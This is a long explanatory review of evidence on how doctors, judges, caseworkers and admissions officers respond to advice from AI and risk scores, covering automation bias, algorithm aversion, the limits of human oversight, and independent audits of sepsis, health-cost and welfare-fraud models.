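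In 67 of the 560 judgements with AI, an expert moved to the other side of the 25% threshold to agree with the program. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 right ones wrong. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include cases where this error was impossible, because the program was right or the expert was already wrong. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first judgement, experts therefore switched to the wrong answer more than 7% of the time.

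The program still reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, even though moving an estimate across the 25% line to agree with it did slightly more harm than good. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample qualifies for sequencing would care more about these moves than about the average error. Some of the 67 changes may have had nothing to do with the program, because an expert who estimates 24% could easily estimate 26% two weeks later. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

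Half of the judgements had a ten-second limit. Experts changed the same number of correct answers to wrong ones with and without the limit (19 of 280 in each case), but those wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it.

### Doctors given faulty advice

An earlier experiment with radiologists produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. To build confidence, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. They then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

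| Radiologists | Correct readings after a correct suggestion | Correct readings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These falls look far worse than the pathologists' 7% partly because they cover only cases with wrong advice. Since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a fall of 60 points among inexperienced readers amounts to 18 of every 100 later readings, and the fall among very experienced readers amounts to 11. The table also compares readings after wrong suggestions with readings after correct ones, not with unaided readings, so part of the fall may come from losing useful help.

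*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of chatbot advice, has the same ambiguity. Its 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, than doctors who received the original suggestions.

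According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss was about 20 points. The trial shows that bad advice can mislead doctors despite their training, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made that comparison and found that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below its level without AI.

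Doctors do better when they are shown which suggestions to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each suggestion. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Each rating averaged the assessments of three other language models, so this safeguard would be weaker against errors that those models shared.

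*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether working doctors would notice a bad algorithm from what happened to their patients, using an invented disease and drug. An AI system labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because patients in both groups were equally likely to recover. After deciding whether to treat each patient, the doctor learned whether that patient had recovered.

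In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated, so the drug's true effectiveness was 0.

| | Patients treated | Doctors' average rating of the drug | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
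| Useful drug, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Useful drug, "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" patients | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" patients | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The labels affected what the doctors saw. In the first experiment, a typical doctor would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 12 in the other, only because the doctor had treated fewer patients in the second group. Anyone who remembered the number of recoveries but forgot the number of patients treated would conclude that the AI was right.

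The doctors had no other information about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so it was reasonable for them to defer to it somewhat. That does not explain why they thought a useless drug worked. A hospital that wants to know whether its patient scores are accurate would do better to tabulate outcomes than to rely on its doctors' impressions.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

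The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm that would outperform the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who named it, ran experiments in which some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts and saw its mistakes. All participants then chose whether to stake a reward on the algorithm's future forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

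In experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019), participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people, which Logg and colleagues called algorithm appreciation. This may conflict with Dietvorst's results because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and had to choose one forecaster, whereas Logg's could combine the advice with their own opinion and usually had not seen the algorithm fail.

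Psychologists measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, is advised 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, while Logg's participants gave algorithms about 0.45. The pathologists in Rosbach's study averaged 0.51 on a similar measure.

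Whether a person gives an algorithm's estimate too much weight depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the algorithm's estimate is *P*/(*P* + *A*), where *P* is the person's average squared error and *A* is the algorithm's. That weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate. If the algorithm's typical error is half the person's, *A* is a quarter of *P* and the best weight is 0.8. Someone who gave that algorithm a weight of 0.45 would be trusting it too little, even though most people give human advice less weight than that.

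Doctors can miss a large potential benefit of a language model even when they have access to it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model and others only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors who took part, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted its answers or not known how to ask for good ones.

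People often follow bad advice from algorithms, but they also fail to use good advice, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that society trusts algorithms too much. It does support the narrower claim that people who review an algorithm's output miss many of its errors, even when they are experts.

### What makes people accept or reject advice

An algorithm's mistakes reduce people's trust in it only if people recognise them. Dietvorst's participants could compare forecasts with results, but the 2,784 participants in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had to spot errors for themselves. They checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Some saw three wrong figures first and others saw three correct ones, but this made no difference to how they treated the next seven. If a score's errors are hard to recognise,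 people may keep trusting it for a long time.

People also miss errors that are hard to check. Beck's participants caught 82% of miscopied numbers, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules. In one table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Participants thus trusted some figures too much and others too little, depending on what they could work out for themselves.

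The effort of making a correction had a smaller effect. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the right one after each rejection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, correctly cites this as evidence that people correct fewer errors when doing so takes extra work, but the extra work also discouraged participants from rejecting correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who did not have to enter anything.

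Participants who had expressed more doubt about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their suspicion helped because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. It would help less with a system that was nearly always right. Vinas and colleagues found no link between doctors' attitudes to AI and how far they followed its labels, which is another reason not to infer behaviour from surveys.

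People with more expertise rely less on algorithms, including good ones. More experienced radiologists and pathologists followed AI less. In Logg's experiments, people who made forecasts for a living gave good algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts need a specific reason to doubt a piece of advice, beyond general confidence in themselves.

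Information about a system's testing can supply such a reason. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and 702 young, university-educated civilians from several countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. This information made almost no difference to civilians.

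Kahn and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets followed it in about 8% of cases and civilians in 18%, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill. The researchers think military training may explain the gap, but their study can't establish this because the civilians took part three years earlier and were right in only 52% of practice rounds, compared with 77% for the cadets. Guessing would give 50%, so many civilians had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

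Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of cases in both groups. This figure seems to include people who kept a correct answer because the AI had agreed with it, so it is not good evidence of distrust.

A good track record can itself make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This can be a sensible use of time. Checking an output is worthwhile if

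*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors that a check would catch, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that an error costs £500, and that a check costs £10 and catches half of all errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, each check saves £25 on average and is worth making. If 2% are wrong, it saves £5 and is not.

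But the person who checks an output often isn't the one harmed by an error. If a claimant loses the £500 and the welfare office pays the £10, the office saves money by never checking, even when one output in ten is wrong. Holding reviewers accountable can give them a reason to catch errors. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate tenth of participants a 75p bonus, which had no clear effect, perhaps because it was so small.

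### Short tasks with low stakes

Beck's participants spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and the doctors who used ChatGPT-4o had 75 minutes for six cases. Mistakes in either experiment could not hurt anyone. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such low stakes may exaggerate automation bias. Several of the studies that found this bias paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

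A trial in real clinics gives similar evidence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. The researchers then tested whether a computer could tell those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. But a test for general differences between notes could easily miss a few harmful errors.

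People can also trust algorithms too much when the stakes are real. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Short experiments may also underestimate errors of omission. Researchers plant many mistakes so that they have enough to count, as in the trials where half of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong. If a system were wrong only once in 100 cases, a doctor who saw six cases would have a 94% chance of seeing no errors. Researchers would have to follow people through hundreds of cases to learn whether they were still checking for errors when one appeared.

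## What officials do with scores in courts and offices

Judges, caseworkers and admissions officers often disregard the scores they receive. Researchers who have studied them at work report much less deference than one would expect from the laboratory experiments. Some officials do change their decisions, depending largely on whether the score comes with a recommendation and who takes the blame for a mistake.

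### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has used formal risk assessments of defendants since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013. It had twelve questions worth up to 24 points in total, including 7 for a defendant who already had a case pending. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges learned the risk level but not the points. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

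The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what followed. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail payments rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The 2011 formula was no longer in use by then, so some of the decline may reflect a change in the scores. But judges had never followed the recommendation very closely and faced no penalty for ignoring it. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge rejected the recommendation in about two thirds of the cases it covered.

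Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before the law added recommendations in June 2011. If recommendations matter only because they give judges information about risk, adding them should have changed nothing. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation, before and after the change.

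Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that rise came from judges who had not looked at the risk level until the law required it. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in such decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. The mistake is visible when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but a needless detention goes unnoticed. After June 2011, a judge who released the wrong person could share the blame with the legislature. The results fit this account, but bail records don't show judges' motives. Some judges may simply have thought they should follow the legislature's recommendation.

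The recommendation also had unequal effects. Before the law, judges were about equally lenient with Black and White defendants who had low or moderate scores. The recommendation then raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than White defendants to get lenient bail even if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

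### Sentencing and a randomised trial

Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

These changes hardly appear in the statewide figures. The American Constitution Society reports that judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders from the usual sentence before Virginia adopted the tool statewide and 33% afterwards. The overall rate can therefore stay almost the same even when some people receive longer sentences and others receive shorter ones.

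Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a trial in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected pre-trial cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release. Randomisation makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of Kentucky before and after a law, but the same caution applies, because one judge's response is weak evidence of how other judges would respond.

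Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool. But people can't always tell what has influenced them, and in Virginia researchers needed sentencing records to detect the scores' effect.

### Caseworkers in discussion

Most field studies infer how officials used a score from the decisions they made. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) also examines what caseworkers said. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Those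 teams looked at the score only after reaching an initial view.

When the score matched a team's own assessment, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. When the score disagreed, caseworkers usually explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to drinking, or left out something they knew. One team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the child was not malnourished and had soap to wash with.

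Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." Another team gave an 8 just as little weight, although children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed these percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. They took a middling score to mean a middling risk, when it meant only that the child ranked near the middle.

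Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, a team that had planned to take no further action reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 and 20). Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

That does not show the caseworkers were wrong. They had to decide whether a new report needed investigating, while the model predicted removal over two years and used no information from the report itself. Still, the county got little from the score at this stage. The recordings date from soon after the score was introduced, when some staff admitted they had not read the training materials, and the cameras may have affected what people said.

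Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, got a different result in Northampton County, where they randomised access to a score across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen.

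The supervisors received the score with the case records, whereas the Douglas teams saw it after they had decided. This may explain why the supervisors used it more, but the counties differed in other ways too. The fall in later referrals is encouraging but hard to interpret. A child in foster care is away from the parents named in the original report, so referrals could fall even if the placement was unnecessary.

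*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports another field experiment, in which giving child-protection workers a score halved the differences in harm between children of different races, sexes and income groups. Effects across many agencies may be smaller. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by only about 1%.

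### Scores that were wrong

Pennsylvania's Allegheny Family Screening Tool miscalculated some of its model's inputs, so staff on the child-abuse hotline sometimes saw the wrong score. This gave researchers an unusual test of human oversight, because they could later work out the correct score and check whether staff had followed the wrong one.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could hear or read the allegation, so they had evidence about the family that the software fault had not affected. This is the best evidence here that reviewers can catch a machine's errors in real work. But many of the errors were small, and staff may still have followed many wrong scores. Overriding a score also did not repair the software, and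 the county discovered the fault only some time after it began using the tool.

Staff in Allegheny also reduced a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and White children would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone. It was 9% when staff made the decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, discretion widened the racial gap. The Allegheny figures do not show which decisions were correct, because children with the same score can face different dangers.

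Such corrections may become rarer as senior workers leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. If senior workers differ because they learned to decide without a score, their replacements could make fewer corrections.

### Two scores for the same applicant

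The earlier finding that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals matters less if officials don't act on the difference. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether they do in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy to predict admission and converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. They did not know which model had produced it and were not told how uncertain it was.

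The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Of these applicants, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower score. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had no substantial effect. Their margin of error allows for an increase of up to about one percentage point from a starting point of 4%, so the more favorable score could have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Nearly half of the disagreements were of only one point, so the average is weak evidence of how officers respond to a large difference.

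Applicants with higher scores were admitted much more often, but this doesn't show that officers relied on the scores. The models had learned from past admissions decisions, so their scores would match new decisions fairly well even if every officer ignored the scores. The experiment can't distinguish officers who paid no attention to the scores from officers who used them but treated a small difference as meaningless.

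### Effects that change with use

Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits over several years, which a short trial would have missed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they kept using a tool.

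They separate several effects that a trial can confuse. Suppose that a caseworker's share of correct decisions depends on experience with a score as follows:

| Caseworker's situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the score | 70% |
| Sees it for the first time | 78% |
| Has used it for a year | 73% |
| Has used it for a year and then loses it | 66% |

The score's immediate benefit is 8 percentage points, but 5 of them disappear as the caseworker gets used to it, perhaps by checking less carefully. An agency that adopted the score permanently would gain 3 points, but its caseworker would do 4 points worse without the score than before.

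In many trials, a coin toss decides whether the official sees the score in each case, so the same person works sometimes with it and sometimes without. If using the score in some cases changes a caseworker as much as using it in all of them, a trial after a year would compare 73% with 66% and show a benefit of 7 points, more than twice the true gain. A trial can also underestimate what the score contributes, because a caseworker who learns from it which families are at risk may make better decisions in the cases without the score.

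Wang and Baiocchi would instead give some decision-makers the tool throughout, others not at all, and the rest for periods that start or end at different times. This requires many decision-makers, and a trial with one judge has only one. Imai and colleagues checked whether seeing the score in one case affected later ones. They found no sign that it did but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

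### Why the laboratory results look different

Laboratory researchers usually measure how people respond to wrong advice, but most field studies measure how a score changes decisions on average, without knowing which scores were wrong. A tool could therefore have almost no average effect and still mislead officials in a few serious cases.

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a suggested answer that they could simply adopt, whereas a caseworker who sees a score of 12 out of 20 still has to decide what to do. Kentucky's judges responded much more to a risk level once the law attached a recommendation to it, so people may defer more readily to a system that proposes a decision.

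Officials often have their own evidence, and in Douglas County they formed a view before seeing the score. The pathologists in the earlier experiment also formed a view first, and they rarely crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Lack of time alone doesn't seem to make officials defer to scores. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, notes that pre-trial hearings last only two to five minutes, yet earlier studies found that court staff used scores unevenly.

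The field evidence does not rule out automation bias. The Douglas teams examined a score's weaknesses only when they disagreed with it. If a team wrongly dismisses a report and the score is also low, nobody has a reason to look again, and the county may never learn of the mistake because it does not investigate the family.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm as long as a person reviews its output or makes the final decision. Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), argues that they can legitimise a faulty tool. In outline:

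1. A requirement for human oversight reassures the public that someone will catch the algorithm's mistakes.
2. People often can't do this reliably.
3. The requirement therefore helps agencies to introduce algorithms whose underlying faults nobody has fixed.

Staff in the hotline study resisted wrong scores, which is evidence against a strong version of the second step. The caseworkers in Douglas County and the judges in Pennsylvania are weaker counterexamples. They rejected or ignored scores, but ignoring every score means ignoring the accurate ones too. Oversight requires people to tell good outputs from bad, and most of these studies did not measure whether they could. Lee and colleagues make the same point about the admissions officers they studied, and cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on an algorithm's least accurate recommendations.

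The evidence from Kentucky also supports Green. Judges' overrides of the scores widened the racial gap, although a defender of the law could have argued that judges were there to correct any unfairness in the scores.

Green's conclusion holds to some extent even where reviewers are good at their job. The Douglas caseworkers could reject a score, but they could not change the model, which predicts removal from home, whereas the county cares about harm to children. Hotline staff also could not repair miscalculated inputs one family at a time. If an agency decides that having a reviewer means it need not check the target or the software, those faults will remain.

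It can also become unclear who is responsible for a decision. According to Albright, a judge can blame a bad release on the recommendation. Its designers can reply that the judge was free to reject it.

Human review is still useful. Without the hotline staff, the county would have made more wrong decisions while the fault lasted. But an agency that cites human oversight as a safeguard should be able to show that its staff override wrong scores more often than right ones. It could check this by having specialists re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where staff agreed with the score.

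### Offices that researchers don't see

Researchers usually need an institution's permission to run a trial or record meetings. Douglas County let researchers film confidential discussions, and the university helped design an experiment on its own admissions. Leaders at both wanted to know how staff used scores. An agency that expects embarrassing results can refuse, so the published studies may overrepresent places where staff feel free to disagree.

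Staff elsewhere have less freedom. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research by Feely, a University of Connecticut academic, on a child-welfare risk assessment in a "tight state", where agencies pressed workers to comply with the assessment. Some workers manipulated it. Workers also escalated cases of families they probably would not have judged to be at risk themselves.

This kind of manipulation can mislead researchers as well as managers. If workers decide what they want to do and then adjust their answers until the tool agrees, the agency's records will show almost perfect compliance. Someone who saw only those records would wrongly conclude that the staff were deferring to the score.

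## Independent tests and audits of scores in use

Most studies of judges and caseworkers take the score as given. Independent auditors examine the score itself, and they have found serious faults in scores that hospitals and welfare offices had relied on for years. They have also found that careful design and an understandable model don't guarantee good results.

### How an audit proceeds

A full audit of a predictive score has six steps:

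1. Fix the claim to be tested. "The score is accurate" is too vague to fail, but "the AUC is at least 0.76 in our hospital" is not.
2. Obtain access to the system and its records.
3. Check whether the target matches the construct.
4. Validate the scores on the institution's own cases.
5. Compare the results for different groups of people.
6. Trace what happens to people because of the score.

An auditor's access often determines how many of these steps they can complete. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only feed in cases and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access covers documents, data and the developer's own tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum because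 it at least provides concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves.

An auditor of predictive scores also needs records of outcomes, because nobody can tell whether a risk score of 40 was reasonable without knowing what happened to people who scored 40. A hospital with these records can therefore learn more about a score's accuracy than a journalist who has only the code.

### Epic's sepsis score

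Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

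The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, though Epic disputed the study.

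Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score, and this would count as a successful prediction. Wong's team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

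Michigan's poor result is consistent with the wider evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

Epic released a new version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying that work on it began in February 2021, before Wong's study appeared, so the audit may not be the only reason for the change. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For the second row of the table, they set each version's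 threshold so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or flag far too many.

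The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't ready, so Wong and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, which means the model would have caught at most about 42% of all cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

Doctors' own suspicions may still account for some of the model's success. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) recorded version 2's scores without showing them to staff, so the scores could not affect treatment. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test,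 which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

Wang and colleagues note that Epic stopped selling the original one-size-fits-all model after the 2021 study and a series of news reports. But according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the alerts save lives.

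### A health score that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access when they audited the health-cost score described earlier, which Wang and colleagues identify as Optum's ImpactPro. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they worked with a large hospital and had the score's inputs, outputs and target, as well as data on the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

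The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for a programme of extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, although Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally sick White patients, probably because they had less access to care or less trust in it, or because doctors treated them differently. A model that predicted costs more accurately would therefore underrate Black patients' illness more reliably.

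To estimate how many Black patients the score had left out, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. Take a White patient above the cut-off and a Black patient below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic illnesses, swap them.
3. Repeat until the patients at the cut-off are equally sick.

The swaps raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but it does not show what a better model would achieve, because the swaps were based on illnesses that patients turned out to have, and no model could have that information in advance.

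In a second experiment, which gives a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on three different targets, without using race, and examined the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
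| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients.

Doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, but their choices hardly corrected the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those among them with the worst predicted health.

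The company confirmed the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This was an experiment, and the researchers still hoped to put such a change into the product.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that this score would have passed a conventional validity check. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they checked the scores against health as well as cost.

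### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, about 1,000 people a year. The model used 500 decision trees to combine 315 facts about each person. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. The city had refused to release the data but accidentally left them in the source code of some charts.

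Because the journalists had access to the model, they could test the effect of each feature. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a woman and everyone in the other to a man, and scored both. Nothing else differed, so any gap in the scores came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. Poor Dutch language skills made a high-risk score about 2.2 times as likely as good ones did. A profile combining several traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a profile of a single Dutch man.

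This method can also show that a suspicious pattern has another cause. Parents were overrepresented among the high-risk cases by a factor of about 1.7. But when Lighthouse gave everyone in the data one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from features that tend to go with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

Another fault was that the training data included too few young people. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than any other feature, and the model gave younger people higher scores on the basis of these few cases.

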